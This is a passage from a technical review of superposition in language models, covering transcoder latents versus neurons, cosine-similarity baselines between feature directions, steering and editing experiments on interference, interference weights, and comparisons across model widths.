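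The count still has weaknesses. Slightly more than half of the 22,000 stable latents are not neuron-like, which makes them candidates for features that neurons share. But some stable latents may be duplicates, and rare features may not be stable. There is also no fixed number of neuron-like latents for a transcoder to discover, because their share depends on training. When Shabalin and Piotrowski started the latents near neurons, the proportion whose input direction resembled a neuron's rose from 11% to 92%. In their top-k transcoders, many other latents stayed close to their random starting directions, so those latents are poor evidence for shared features.

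Neuron-like latents were rare in early layers. Shabalin and Piotrowski suggest that neurons may be more polysemantic there, which would agree with the phrase study, but how they trained the transcoder also affected the early-layer results. They also found that when Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", it activates three polysemantic neurons in a late layer instead of one dedicated neuron. Transcoder latents that combined two to four neurons represented "red" more cleanly.

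The difference between transcoder latents and single neurons is clearest for two-word phrases. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested 1,500 phrases and checked whether the text that most strongly activated the best latent or neuron contained the phrase. It did for 76% of phrases with the transcoder, but for almost none with single neurons. Single neurons still distinguished the phrases very well from other examples in the test data, so that measure was misleading, as it was for sparse probes. Shabalin and Piotrowski are not sure that the model itself represents every phrase the transcoder found, but the result is consistent with a layer that dedicates neurons to frequent features and makes rare features share them. In Gemma 4 26B A4B, a mixture-of-experts model with many more neurons to divide among phrases, single neurons matched 20% of the phrases.

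## Measuring the angles between feature directions

Directions that outnumber the dimensions can't all be perpendicular, so superposition should show up in the angles between features. To measure these angles, researchers first get a direction for each feature. It can be the weights of a linear probe, a latent's direction in a dictionary, or a *mean difference* (the average activation on texts with a property minus the average on texts without it). They then divide each direction by its length and take the dot product of every pair. This gives the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular directions and −1 for opposite ones. Researchers also need a baseline, because the cosines mean little on their own.

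### What chance and arithmetic produce

The cosine between two random directions in d dimensions averages 0, with a standard deviation of about 1/√d, or 0.036 in the 768 dimensions of GPT-2's residual stream. Even an untrained model would therefore have nearly perpendicular directions, so finding them proves little.

Arithmetic also sets a minimum. Take n unit vectors and divide their total squared length among d perpendicular axes, the ones PCA finds if it does not subtract the mean. Call the shares λ₁ to λ_d, which add up to 1. The average squared cosine over all pairs, including each vector paired with itself, is exactly λ₁² + … + λ_d². This sum is smallest when the shares are equal, and it is then 1/d. Leaving out the self-pairs gives an average squared cosine of at least

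(n − d) / (d(n − 1))

At least one pair must have a squared cosine at or above the average, so the largest absolute cosine is at least the square root of this number. This minimum, called the *Welch bound*, is 0.035 for 16,384 vectors in 768 dimensions.

| For 16,384 directions | 768 dimensions | 4,096 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Welch bound | 0.035 | 0.014 |
| Typical size of a random cosine (standard deviation) | 0.036 | 0.016 |
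| Absolute cosine of a random direction with its closest neighbor | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| Largest absolute cosine among all random pairs | 0.21 | 0.09 |

In 768 dimensions, random directions are within 3% of the lowest possible typical overlap. Careful packing of features could avoid the worst overlaps but could hardly lower the typical one, so the typical cosine can't distinguish it from chance. Any dictionary with more latents than dimensions must also have some overlap, regardless of the model.

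The third row of the table matters because many papers report each latent's closest match. *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (2026) compares a dictionary fitted to the changes that fine-tuning makes with a published dictionary for the original model, in 3,584 dimensions. The closest matches had a mean cosine of 0.071 and a median of about 0.066. The best of 16,384 random candidates would typically reach 0.066 too, so apart from a few real matches, the two dictionaries look unrelated. The paper calls the mean slightly above the random value of about 0, but that is the expected cosine for a single random pair.

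*SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark with artificial features, measures superposition by how closely each feature direction matches its nearest neighbor, on average, with 0 meaning no superposition. But the score can be above 0 even when features don't outnumber dimensions. For example, 500 random directions in 768 dimensions would score about 0.12, and a linear readout could still recover all 500 features without interference.

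### Which vectors to compare

Interference depends on the dot product between one feature's probe and another feature's direction, so the angles between feature directions can be a misleading measure of it. Garg and colleagues prove this by constructing arrangements in which many feature directions are highly correlated with one another, as are many probe directions, yet every feature can be read accurately from about as few dimensions as the best arrangements need.

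Each latent in a dictionary has both kinds of vector, an encoder direction that reads and a decoder direction that writes. According to *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026), the average cosine between the two is about 0.8 in most layers of Gemma-2-9B, about 0.55 in its early layers, and clearly lower in Llama-3.1-8B. Most studies compare decoder directions. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) defends this choice by arguing that the need for sparsity largely determines encoder directions, whereas decoder directions reflect meaning. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) gives the choice some support, finding that decoder cosines above 0.5 between latents from two small GPT-2 dictionaries closely tracked how similarly the latents activate (R² of 0.87).

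Different methods also give different directions for what should be one feature. *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (2025) obtained one direction from a dictionary latent and another from a mean difference for each of eight output languages. The cosine between the two ranged from 0.30 for Hindi to 0.52 for Italian. The mean differences for most pairs of languages had cosines above 0.45, and the cosine for Hindi and Bengali was above 0.6. Taking mean differences can produce similar cosines by itself, though related languages may well share something in the model. If a, b and c are perpendicular and equally long, a − c and b − c have a cosine of exactly 0.5, so subtracting the same reference average from two unrelated features makes them look related.

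How a dictionary is trained also affects its angles. In the earlier example with ten colors and ten shapes in 20 perpendicular directions, the sparsity penalty favors a latent for each of the 100 combinations. "Green square" and "green circle" then have a cosine of 0.5, although none of the model's own features overlap. Training methods that discourage such combinations give lower cosines. *C²R* (2026) proposes one such method and reports that the average cosine between a latent and its closest match is clearly lower than in two standard designs.

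In *Superposition Without Interference?*, Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026) continued training a published dictionary of 65,536 latents for Gemma 2 2B, using four strengths of penalty on overlap between its directions. They then adapted the language model to each version. Overlap was highest with no penalty and fell steadily as the penalty increased, while accuracy on grade-school math problems did not differ significantly. They conclude that features don't tend toward perpendicular directions unless something pushes them. That goes further than the evidence, because they measured the dictionary's directions and also changed the model. The experiment does show that dictionaries with quite different angles can support similar performance.

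### Uneven activation spaces

The random baseline assumes that directions fill the space evenly, but those in real activations and dictionaries do not. The simplest departure from evenness is a component that the vectors share. Luisto (2025), in *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors*, calculated the cosines between all pairs of token embeddings in 13 models. In GPT-2, they average 0.27 with a standard deviation of 0.054, compared with 0 and 0.036 for random vectors. In DistilBERT, the average is 0.53. Averages this far above zero suggest that the embeddings share a large component. That component takes up one dimension, and a probe perpendicular to it would be unaffected by it, so a high average cosine need not mean much interference.

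Guha (2026), in *Representational Capacity*, measured the cosines between token embeddings in 45 open models and summarized each model by its mean cosine plus two standard deviations. This value is below 0.1 for 31 models and above 0.2 for the other 14, reaching 0.999 for Gemma 7B. Nearly all of those 14 use the same vectors to read tokens in and to score them at the output. Guha takes a low value as a sign that a model uses superposition and a high value as a sign that it doesn't, at least in its embeddings.

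Guha also argues that training packs embeddings much more tightly than chance, but the argument compares two different measures. Llama 2 7B has 32,000 tokens and a figure of 0.0645, and Guha estimates that only about 277 random directions could keep all their cosines below that value. The model's figure, however, is a threshold that roughly 2% of its pairs, or more than ten million, would exceed if the cosines were normally distributed. Measured the same way, random vectors in 4,096 dimensions have a figure of 0.031. The trained embeddings therefore overlap about twice as much as random ones, and every other model in the low group also exceeds its random value.

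Some of that extra overlap has an obvious source, since "cat", "Cat" and "cats" have similar embeddings. In any case, these are vectors for single tokens, which can be told apart even before training. Guha's assumption that features inside the model tolerate about as much overlap as the embeddings is untested. (The vectors that score output tokens have overlaps of their own, which change with the width of the model.)

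Dictionary directions are also unevenly spread. *The Geometry of Concepts* (2024) found that the variance of decoder directions falls off as a power law from one principal component to the next, most steeply in the middle layers, but did not establish why. If the shares of variance along 768 axes fell off as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, the formula for the average squared cosine would give a typical cosine of 0.18. That is five times the value for evenly spread directions, and it does not require any particular pair of features to be related. A fairer baseline would use random directions that are as unevenly spread as the real ones.

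An uneven space can also hide structure from cosine similarity. *When Cosine Similarity Fails to Reflect Linearly Accessible Structure in Dialogue Models* (2026) tested whether activations reveal which of 30 personas is speaking, using a score on which 0.5 is chance. In a Llama model, a linear probe scored 0.97, while cosine similarity between activations scored about 0.77. Cosine similarity within 10 well-chosen dimensions out of 4,096 scored 0.91. Cosine similarity across all dimensions gives weight to every direction in which activations vary a lot, even if that direction is unrelated to the feature being measured.

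### Directions that align by meaning

If the angles between features were only a side effect of fitting many of them into a small space, overlaps should have little to do with meaning. Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026) tested this in *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, using a survey in which 1,750 people in the United States had rated 360 words on scales such as soft–hard and beautiful–ugly. For each of 32 scales, they took ten pairs of antonyms and averaged the differences between the model's activations for the two words in each pair. This gave 32 directions, or semantic axes, in Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 70B.

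A word's position along an axis correlated with its human ratings on that scale, with correlations ranging from just over 0.3 to more than 0.8 across scales. The more similarly people rated words on two scales, the higher the cosine between the two axes tended to be. Two Qwen models gave similar results.

The 32 axes overlapped a lot. Their first three principal components explained more than 45% of their variance in the smaller model and more than 33% in the larger one, whereas any three would explain 9.4% if the axes were perpendicular. If the axes are scaled to equal length, this means a typical cosine between them of at least 0.22 in the smaller model and 0.15 in the larger one, compared with 0.018 and 0.011 for random directions.

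Crowding among the axes can't explain this, because 32 directions fit easily into 3,072 dimensions. The overlap is evidence that models don't simply keep features as far apart as possible. Kozlowski and Boutyline think models use the alignment to share information between related features, and steering along one axis does shift the model's answers on others. But their method could exaggerate the overlap. "Beautiful" and "ugly" describe different appearances, but "beautiful" is also more positive. Even if the model had perpendicular features for appearance and positivity, the mean difference would mix them. The axis for any other scale with a good and a bad end would also include positivity, so the two axes would overlap.

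### Overlap that helps

Prieto and colleagues describe linear superposition, in which overlap between correlated features improves the reading of both. The usual account of superposition, by contrast, treats all overlap as noise for a ReLU to filter out.

Take two words that always occur together, stored in a single dimension with w₁ = w₂ = 1/√2. The activation is (f₁ + f₂)/√2, and reading the first word along its own direction gives

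½f₁ + ½f₂

Half of this reading is interference from the second word, but the reading is exactly right because f₂ always equals f₁. If the two words occurred independently, the reading would be ½ whenever only one was present. Real pairs of words lie between these extremes, and more of the interference is useful when the words are more strongly correlated.

Prieto and colleagues first trained small autoencoders on 12 artificial features, each correlated with its neighbors in a cycle. With fewer than six dimensions, the autoencoder with a ReLU arranged the features in a circle that followed the correlations, which made their overlap helpful. With six to ten dimensions, it put them in opposite pairs and used the ReLU to filter interference. With 12, it gave each feature a direction perpendicular to the others, so none overlapped.

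They then trained an autoencoder on real text, to record which of 10,000 common words appeared in a chunk of Wikipedia. When they compressed the words into 200 dimensions, words with related meanings formed clusters. The clusters weakened at 800 dimensions but came back when training included weight decay, which penalizes large weights. Weight decay favors the helpful kind of overlap because it needs a total squared length of only about one per dimension, while filtering needs a direction of about unit length for every feature. Language models are usually trained with weight decay too, so it may favor the same kind of overlap in them.

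The directions for the months formed a circle in calendar order, because January appears in the same chunks as December and February more often than with August. The autoencoder hardly recovered "Beatles" when it was the only word present, but the surnames of the band members added evidence for it. In 81% of the test samples that contained "Beatles", the other words helped the autoencoder recover it. When the same context appeared without "Beatles", the ReLU and the negative bias suppressed most of the false signal for it.

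If a word counts as reconstructed when at least half of its variance is explained, the network with 800 dimensions could reconstruct the 522 most frequent words with a linear readout, and another 4,073 needed the ReLU. One small network can therefore contain both overlap that helps reconstruction and overlap that adds noise. Because these networks reconstruct lists of words rather than predict text, they show only that correlations are enough to produce clusters and circles like those in language models. Bricken et al. and Templeton et al. both found such clusters in their dictionaries. A positive cosine between two related latents could result from the model's compression or from the way training fits a dictionary.

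### Features with more than one dimension

Feature directions can form orderly patterns without correlation or superposition. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to give the compass direction from one US city to another, using the 1,000 largest cities. Every pair of cities occurred equally often, yet the city vectors formed a map. The network had learned two coordinates for each city, which a linear probe could predict for held-out cities (R² of 0.98). Someone who treated each city as a separate feature would find a thousand overlapping directions, even though the network represented each city's location with just two numbers.

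Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, argue that language models also have features that need several dimensions. They count a feature as truly multi-dimensional if no rotation splits it into parts that are independent or never active together. By this definition, latitude and longitude could be two separate features if they vary independently, but position on a circle is one two-dimensional feature.

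A dictionary tends to cover a circle with many latents that have high cosines with their neighbors, as with the 52 latents for the weeks of the year. To search for circles, Engels and colleagues therefore grouped latents by cosine, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time, and looked at the shapes. They found the days of the week and the months in order around circles in both GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, and the years of the 20th century in GPT-2.

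They therefore restate the superposition hypothesis in terms of low-dimensional subspaces that are nearly perpendicular to each other. High cosines within a subspace then don't count as interference, and only the angles between subspaces matter. This also raises the random baseline. The overlap between two planes is the largest cosine between a direction in one and a direction in the other. For random planes in 768 dimensions, it averages about 0.064, more than twice the average absolute cosine between two random directions.

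It is not always clear whether a circle is one feature or several. According to *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis*, a post on the Alignment Forum, the interesting finding is that the days of the week appear in order around the circle, because the superposition hypothesis makes no prediction about their order. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) examined how later layers use the weekday circle in Llama-3.1-8B. They moved the activation at an early layer around the circle in equal steps. The output changed little near each day and quickly between days, as one would expect from seven separate states. Moving halfway toward the next day changed the model's predicted hour for an event by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large move in a direction outside the circle's plane changed it by one to two hours. When a prompt was ambiguous between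 two days, the activation mostly stayed in line with one of them and moved toward the center of the circle.

The same study shows how much angles depend on the point they are measured from. The preceding text shifted all seven days together, and subtracting this shift reduced the scatter within each day from 0.65 to 0.23 of the circle's radius. If the shared part of the seven vectors were three times as long as the radius and perpendicular to the circle, neighboring days would have a cosine of 0.96 and the most distant ones 0.81. Subtracting the shared part would change these to 0.62 and −0.90.

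The evidence from later layers favors seven separate states, one for each day. Seven points can differ from their average in up to six dimensions, and the plane of the circle contains only the two in which they differ most. The seven states would look like small-scale superposition if they were confined to that plane, but the model may have room to separate the days in the other four dimensions.

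## Testing whether active features disturb one another

Overlapping feature directions make interference possible, but that interference may not affect what a model does. If it does, the model should sometimes behave as though one feature were present when a different one is. Adding one feature's direction to an activation vector changes the vector's dot product with every direction that overlaps it. This is a mathematical fact and needs no experiment. Whether later layers respond to the change does need testing, and the test has to look at the model's output.

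### False presences and misjudged strengths

Suppose two features have directions with a cosine of 0.3, and each has strength 1 when present. If only the second is present, the first still gets a reading of 0.3. This is alternating interference, and a threshold of 0.5 removes it. If both are present, the first gets a reading of 1.3. A threshold can't correct this simultaneous interference, because the next layer would receive the same 1.3 if the first feature had strength 1.3 and the second were absent.

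As in the example of two features in one dimension, two independent features that are each present with probability p are both present with probability p². Making them ten times rarer therefore makes simultaneous interference a hundred times rarer, but alternating interference only about ten times rarer. Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026) use this argument in *Unifying and Beyond the Theory of Pervasive Capability Degradation* to explain why training on varied text can sustain superposition. They note that the argument depends on the text, because fine-tuning on a narrow subject makes some features appear together nearly all the time. In their theory, this rearranges the feature directions and damages the model's other abilities.

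The argument applies to one pair of features at a time, but a model has many pairs. With 5,000 independent features, each present on 1% of tokens, about 50 are active on each token, forming roughly 1,200 pairs. With 50,000 features, each present on 0.1% of tokens, the numbers of active features and pairs are about the same. Rarity therefore reduces total interference only if the model doesn't also represent proportionally more features.

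### Fifty active features in 768 dimensions

Take a residual stream with 768 dimensions, as in GPT-2 small, and features with random directions. We want to read one feature while 50 others are active, each with strength 1. Each of the 50 adds its cosine with the feature we are reading. As with the random baseline for angles, these cosines average 0 and have a variance of 1/768. Variances of independent errors add up, so the standard deviation of the total error is

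√(50/768) ≈ 0.26

Miller and colleagues derive a more general version. If k active features have independent strengths with mean 0 and variance σ², the mean squared error of a reading is about kσ²μ, where μ is the average squared cosine between features.

How much an error of 0.26 matters depends on the threshold and on how rare the feature is. With a threshold of 0.5, an absent feature is wrongly detected about 2.5% of the time. If the feature is present on one token in a thousand, a thousand tokens give about 25 false alarms and one correct detection. Raising the threshold to 1 nearly eliminates the false alarms but misses the feature half the time it is present. Using a wider vector helps more, since the standard deviation falls to 0.11 in 4,096 dimensions.

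The example also shows why experiments on single pairs of features are difficult. Activating one more feature typically changes the reading by only 0.036, about a seventh of the existing error. To see an effect, researchers have to choose pairs with unusually high overlap or push a feature far beyond its usual strength, and both choices make the result harder to interpret.

### Steering along an overlapping direction

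Gong, Lai and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test on language models in *Signal in the Noise*. They used published dictionaries of 32,768 latents for Pythia-70M and GPT-2 small. For each target latent, they looked for others that overlapped with it in direction but had little in common with it in the descriptions GPT-4o-mini wrote. They then steered the model along each of these other latents' directions and measured whether its next-token predictions moved toward the tokens that most strongly activate the target.

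The experiment used unfinished sentences that a target token could complete. It covered 180 targets in Pythia-70M and 480 in GPT-2 small, with overlaps in five bands from 0–0.1 to 0.4–1. Steering along a random latent served as the control. Predictions moved more toward the target when the overlap was higher, and this held in a regression that controlled for the similarity of the descriptions. The effect was roughly a hundred times weaker in GPT-2 small than in Pythia-70M. Excluding targets that barely responded even to their own direction reduced the gap to about tenfold.

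In one example, Gong and colleagues gave Pythia-70M the prompt "In the next week, we will go to" and steered it along a latent for particular surnames. The probability of "Berlin" rose by 0.025 and that of "London" by 0.012. Interference between features would produce this kind of effect, but surnames and city names are both proper nouns, and a later layer could have learned to follow one sort of name with another.

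Another example raises doubts about the main measure. The target latent was for sadness, the steering latent was for good or bad outcomes of events, and the sentence was "After hearing the bad news, she felt incredibly". Steering made "grateful", "blessed" and "excited" more likely. On the main measure, any token whose embedding resembles a target token's adds to the score, and words for opposite emotions can have similar embeddings. The two latents are also related in meaning.

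The choice of steering strength is also a problem. For each sentence, the researchers tried strengths from −20 to 20 and kept the one that moved the predictions most toward the target. Even a useless direction will seem to help if only the best of many attempts is reported, so only the difference from the random control matters. By allowing negative strengths, the researchers also missed a chance to test a precise prediction. If overlap is the cause, two directions with a positive cosine should help each other at positive strengths and hinder each other at negative ones.

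Strong steering can also damage the model. In a separate check on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 149 of 174 steering vectors, applied at a quarter of their original strength, lowered accuracy on a test of common-sense sentence completion. The average loss was 2.8 points from a baseline of 77.2%. Similarly, in an experiment on single neurons, amplifying those linked to more than 500 groups of latents changed the output dramatically, while silencing them had less effect than silencing neurons with fewer links. Amplification multiplied a neuron's activation by up to 20, which took it outside its usual range, whereas silencing kept it within that range.

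The results of the team's second method do not fit the overlap explanation well. This method used a gradient computed from the token that activates a latent most, instead of the latent's own direction. These vectors had about ten times the effect, but the effect no longer depended much on overlap. The target's own gradient also worked less well than those of other latents, although it should have worked best if overlap with the target were responsible.

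### Transfer to larger models

A third method avoids artificial activations by activating the overlapping latent with text placed before the prompt. Gong and colleagues used it to test whether overlaps found in the two small models also predict the behavior of larger ones. For location latents, for example, they collected tokens that activate overlapping latents, inserted them before an unfinished sentence, and checked whether location words entered the model's top 30 predictions. The table compares these tokens with random ones for four of the eight types of target.

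| Target | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | 20.8% vs 18.2% | 12.7% vs 10.7% | 28.2% vs 24.5% |
| Science | 20.1% vs 17.9% | 20.4% vs 20.2% | 48.2% vs 42.2% |
| Emotions | 27.9% vs 29.4% | 13.9% vs 13.5% | 44.9% vs 40.4% |
| Colors | 22.0% vs 21.0% | 13.6% vs 15.7% | 19.1% vs 18.4% |

Across all eight types and three models, the advantage over random tokens averages about 1.5 percentage points, and 15 of the 24 comparisons are statistically significant in the predicted direction, so there is some transfer, but it is small. Gradient steering succeeded more than 95% of the time for locations, names and emotions in large models, but only after the researchers tuned its strength.

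The results in the two small models are more surprising. Tokens with high overlap did worse than random ones in 7 of the 16 comparisons, even though the overlaps come from these models and the effect should be clearest there. For science words in Pythia-70M, the success rate was 23.1% for high-overlap tokens and 28.6% for random ones.

Gong and colleagues conclude from the transfer that superposition in language models is "NOT random". But if two features overlap only because a model has too few dimensions to keep them orthogonal, there is little reason to expect the same overlap in a separately trained model. The shared overlap is easier to explain if the features are related in the training text. The pairs behind the transfer also overlap far more than chance would explain. In Pythia-70M's residual stream, a cosine of 0.4 is nine times the typical size for random directions.

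The team's checks provide some evidence that the pairs are related. Two language models examined 459,229 pairs that both small models shared, with overlaps above 0.4 and dissimilar descriptions, and at least one of the two found a plausible connection in 27.7% of them. In a stricter test, GPT-5-mini compared high-overlap pairs with low-overlap pairs whose descriptions were about equally dissimilar, and it chose the high-overlap pair as more related 64.3% of the time. Description similarity therefore misses part of the relation between features, so a regression that controls for it doesn't fully control for meaning.

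Some connections are about spelling. For example, a latent for playing cards and a latent for references to economic studies probably overlap because of an author named Card. Other pairs, such as New Guinea and file compression, have no obvious link. A dictionary error could also produce an overlap if a latent described as detecting one thing partly represents another. The experiment provides modest evidence that overlapping directions influence the same outputs, but doesn't establish that the overlap between unrelated features is the reason.

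### Editing a model after reducing the overlap

Another approach is to change the overlap and see whether edits become cleaner. Miller and colleagues did this with the Gemma 2 2B dictionaries they had trained under four strengths of an overlap penalty. All the model's information at that layer passed through the dictionary, so the model had to use the directions the penalty produced.

They found 12 latents for male first names and chose 30 grade-school math problems about men. Whenever the latent for the name in the problem became active, they set it to zero and inserted the latent for one of the other 11 names, making 3,960 edits per dictionary. An ideal edit would change only the name in the solution.

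All four versions almost always dropped the old name. The new name appeared in 62.2% of solutions with no penalty and in 74.9% with the strongest penalty. Accuracy on the problems did not differ significantly, but accuracy is a weak test of side effects here because a person's name doesn't affect the answer.

Two other metrics measure side effects more directly. The first is the share of the original solution's tokens that remain, in the same order, in the edited solution. The second is how much the edit changes the overall mix of active latents, where 0 means no change.

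| Penalty | Text preserved | Change in active latents |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.763 | 0.222 |
| Weak | 0.746 | 0.254 |
| Medium | 0.730 | 0.235 |
| Strong | 0.773 | 0.214 |

The strong penalty did slightly better than no penalty on both measures, but the weak and medium penalties did worse. Overlap fell steadily as the penalty increased, so side effects should have fallen steadily too if overlap were their main cause. The rate of successful name swaps did rise with the penalty, so it is better evidence, but it shows that an inserted feature works more reliably, not that other features are less disturbed.

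The 12 latents all represent first names, so any overlap between them may reflect what the names have in common. The penalty could make swaps easier by separating these related features, which would not show whether unrelated features interfere. The researchers also adapted the language model separately to each dictionary, which may account for some of the improvement. They used an inserted strength of 200, chosen from a range of 10 to 500 because it reliably removed the old name. That strength may be far from natural for some latents, but this is less of a concern than in the steering experiments because strengths of 100, 150 and 300 gave similar results.

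Miller and colleagues replaced the latent for "Mike" with one that responds to aquariums. The model wrote about "Aquaman" and still reached the correct answer, 624. An aquarium latent does not name a superhero, so later layers must have combined it with context that required a person. An experimenter who saw only the output could easily mistake this for overlap between the model's features for aquariums and superheroes.

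### Interference in the connections between features

If features share directions, the connections between them have to share weights. For example, a model with a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and a residual stream 256 numbers wide has about 16.8 million possible connections between tokens on the direct path from the current token to predicting the next. Two matrices of about a million numbers each determine all of these connections, so training can't adjust each one separately. Strengthening a useful connection also changes others. An *interference weight* is a connection that results from this sharing and either does nothing useful or makes predictions worse.

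Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, demonstrated the effect in a network that compresses 100 artificial features into 20 dimensions and reconstructs them. Ideally, each feature would connect only to itself, so any weight connecting two different features is interference. The researchers trained the network twice from different random starts, and only the useful weights matched between the two runs.

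Their evidence from a real model was only that it resembled the toy model. In the one-layer transformer of Bricken and colleagues, the connections from latents to output tokens had a similar distribution, and plots comparing two training runs also looked similar. Olah and colleagues chose toy settings that would reproduce these plots, and even stopped training early to improve the match. The match shows that interference weights could produce such plots, but it doesn't show that they did so in the real model. Olah and colleagues ask readers to treat the note as preliminary.

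In the toy model, connections that recur in separate training runs are the useful ones, which suggests that the overlaps shared by Pythia-70M and GPT-2 small in the transfer experiment may reflect real relations in the text. But the shared overlaps could also be interference, which can follow the structure of the data too. In another toy network, where features came in two sets that never occurred together, connections between the sets were distributed differently from connections within them.

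In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) then found interference weights in a trained transformer by measuring their effects. The model has one layer, about 2.9 million parameters, and the same vocabulary and width as the example above. It can complete the word "ACETYLCHOLINE" by predicting "E" after "IN". Yet the strongest direct connection from "IN" goes to "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever this connection affects the prediction, it makes the prediction worse.

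This result avoids most of the problems with the other experiments. The features are tokens, so the experiment doesn't depend on a learned dictionary that could be wrong. The connection between them is direct, so a later layer can't have created it. The researchers remove one connection at a time and calculate the average change in loss. Removing a single connection disturbs the model far less than strong steering does. Finally, a useful relation in meaning between the tokens can't explain a connection that only harms the model's predictions.

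It also shows how little damage interference may do. Other connections suppress "utions" so strongly that the interference hardly affects the final probabilities. Its effect is about a thousand times smaller than that of the most important connections from "IN". In a random sample of 7,765 connections, including some to and from a transcoder's latents, the total harm from harmful connections was about 8% of the total benefit from helpful ones. In each group of connections, the most influential helpful one had at least ten times the effect of any harmful one.

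Turner and colleagues expanded the model into about 331 million such connections. Removing the 70% with the least effect on the output raised the loss from about 3.4 nats (the unit of loss with natural logarithms) by only 0.01. Most of the connections therefore matter very little, though some of these are slightly helpful and so are not interference weights.

Incomplete training is the main remaining alternative explanation. The model's loss was still falling when training stopped, so some harmful connections might have disappeared with more training. Turner and colleagues argue that nothing would make the "utions" connection large if training could set each connection independently. One could test their argument by training the same model with a wider residual stream, or with a separate weight for each pair of tokens, and checking whether the connection shrinks.

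The model is also very small, and tokens are the easiest features to identify. The same group had earlier studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic, and seen many connections between latents that were never active together across millions of tokens. These connections could be interference weights, but nobody had measured their effect on the loss.

### How to isolate overlap as the cause

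A better steering experiment would divide the steering direction into two parts. Suppose the target has direction w₁, the other feature has direction w₂, and their cosine is 0.4. Then

w₂ = 0.4w₁ + r

where r is perpendicular to w₁ and has a length of about 0.92. If overlap causes the effect on the target, adding 0.4w₁ alone should reproduce most of it, and adding r alone should have almost none. If later layers link the two features, r should still work, because it keeps most of what makes the second feature recognizable. The usual comparison with a random latent can't distinguish these cases.

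The model may read the target along a direction other than w₁, so the researcher should first find the direction to which the target's effect on the output is most sensitive, and divide w₂ along that one instead. Other precautions deal with the remaining rivals:

| Rival explanation | Precaution |
|---|---|
| The features are related | Match pairs for how often they occur together, spelling and meaning, and vary only the overlap |
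| The dictionary is wrong | Use known features such as tokens, or latents that recur across training runs and have tested effects |
| The intervention is too strong | Add no more of the feature than it reaches in ordinary text, and fix the strength in advance |
| Any disturbance has this effect | Include pairs with negative overlap, which should push the target the other way |

The researcher could also skip steering and use ordinary text in which the target is absent. The additive model predicts how much the other active features should make the target seem present on each token. If the language model makes more errors consistent with the target being present as this predicted interference rises, after controlling for the text's topic, then overlap affects the language model under normal conditions.

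## Comparing models of different width and scale

Steering and overlap penalties change a model after training, whereas comparing models of different widths shows how the number of available dimensions affects what training produces. A wider model might need less superposition because its features can move further apart. Alternatively, it might also learn more features, enough to fill the added dimensions or exceed them.

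Both can be right because they concern different measurements. Suppose a model of width 1,024 represents 10,000 features in random directions, each present on 0.5% of tokens with strength 1. A model twice as wide represents the same features plus 30,000 rarer ones, each present on 0.01% of tokens.

| | Narrow model | Wide model |
|---|---|---|
| Features per dimension | 9.8 | 19.5 |
| Average number of active features | 50 | 53 |
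| Standard deviation of interference | 0.22 | 0.16 |

The wide model has twice as much superposition, measured by the number of features, but each feature can be read with less interference. If the new features were as common as the old ones, 200 would be active at a time and the interference would rise to 0.31. Whether interference rises or falls therefore depends on how many features a larger model adds and how often they occur. Language has a long tail of rare names, phrases and facts, so the case in the table, where the new features are rarer, is more plausible.

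### Sparse probes in seven Pythia models

Gurnee and colleagues ran their sparse probes on seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each collection of features, they reduced the number of neurons a probe could use from 256 to 1 and recorded the best score that any layer reached on held-out text. On average, larger models needed fewer neurons to reach a given score.

The average combines several different trends. Representations of programming languages and facts about people became sparser with scale, and only the larger models had single neurons that represented some of these features well. Representations of parts of speech and the two-word phrases changed little. The smallest models seemed to have the sparsest representations of some of the simplest properties of a token's spelling.

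Gurnee and colleagues suggest two processes behind this. Models may learn features roughly in order of how much each one lowers the loss, so even a small model would represent parts of speech, while neurons for an athlete's sport would appear only in larger models. Features may also split as models grow. A small model might have one neuron for words in capital letters, while a large one has separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in Python code and people shouting on the internet. A probe for "all capitals" then needs several neurons, although each is more specific.

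Sparser probes do not imply less superposition, because the sweep did not measure how many other features each neuron takes part in.

The phrases matter most here because they were the clearest candidates for shared neurons. A layer of the largest model has 16,384 neurons, eight times as many as the 2,048 in the smallest. If phrases share neurons only because neurons are scarce, one might expect some common phrases to have their own neurons in the largest model. The larger models may instead have used the extra neurons to represent more phrases. The test could also have missed a change, since single neurons already separated the phrases almost perfectly from the examples in the dataset.

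Larger models also have more neurons to search, so the best of 524,288 would probably look more selective than the best of 12,288 even if the typical neuron were no different. A neuron can perform well in a probe without being important to the model. For example, removing context neurons has less effect in larger models.

### Overlap between output vectors

In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) compared models from the OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia families, ranging from about 100 million to about 70 billion parameters. They treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature and took its direction from its row in the output matrix.

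They first measured the length of each row. In their toy model, a row with near-zero length belongs to a feature the network ignores. No row in the language models had zero length, and the tokens far outnumber the dimensions, so they conclude that the models are in "strong superposition", where the model represents every feature and the representations overlap. Like the argument from vocabulary size, this conclusion depends on treating tokens as features, but a model can give every token its own output vector without holding a separately readable value for each.

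Liu and colleagues then calculated the average squared cosine between rows. The smallest possible average, from the calculation behind the Welch bound, is close to 1/m when directions far outnumber the m dimensions, so doubling the width should halve the overlap. The measurements roughly followed this pattern, but they did not fit a line to the data because of the noise.

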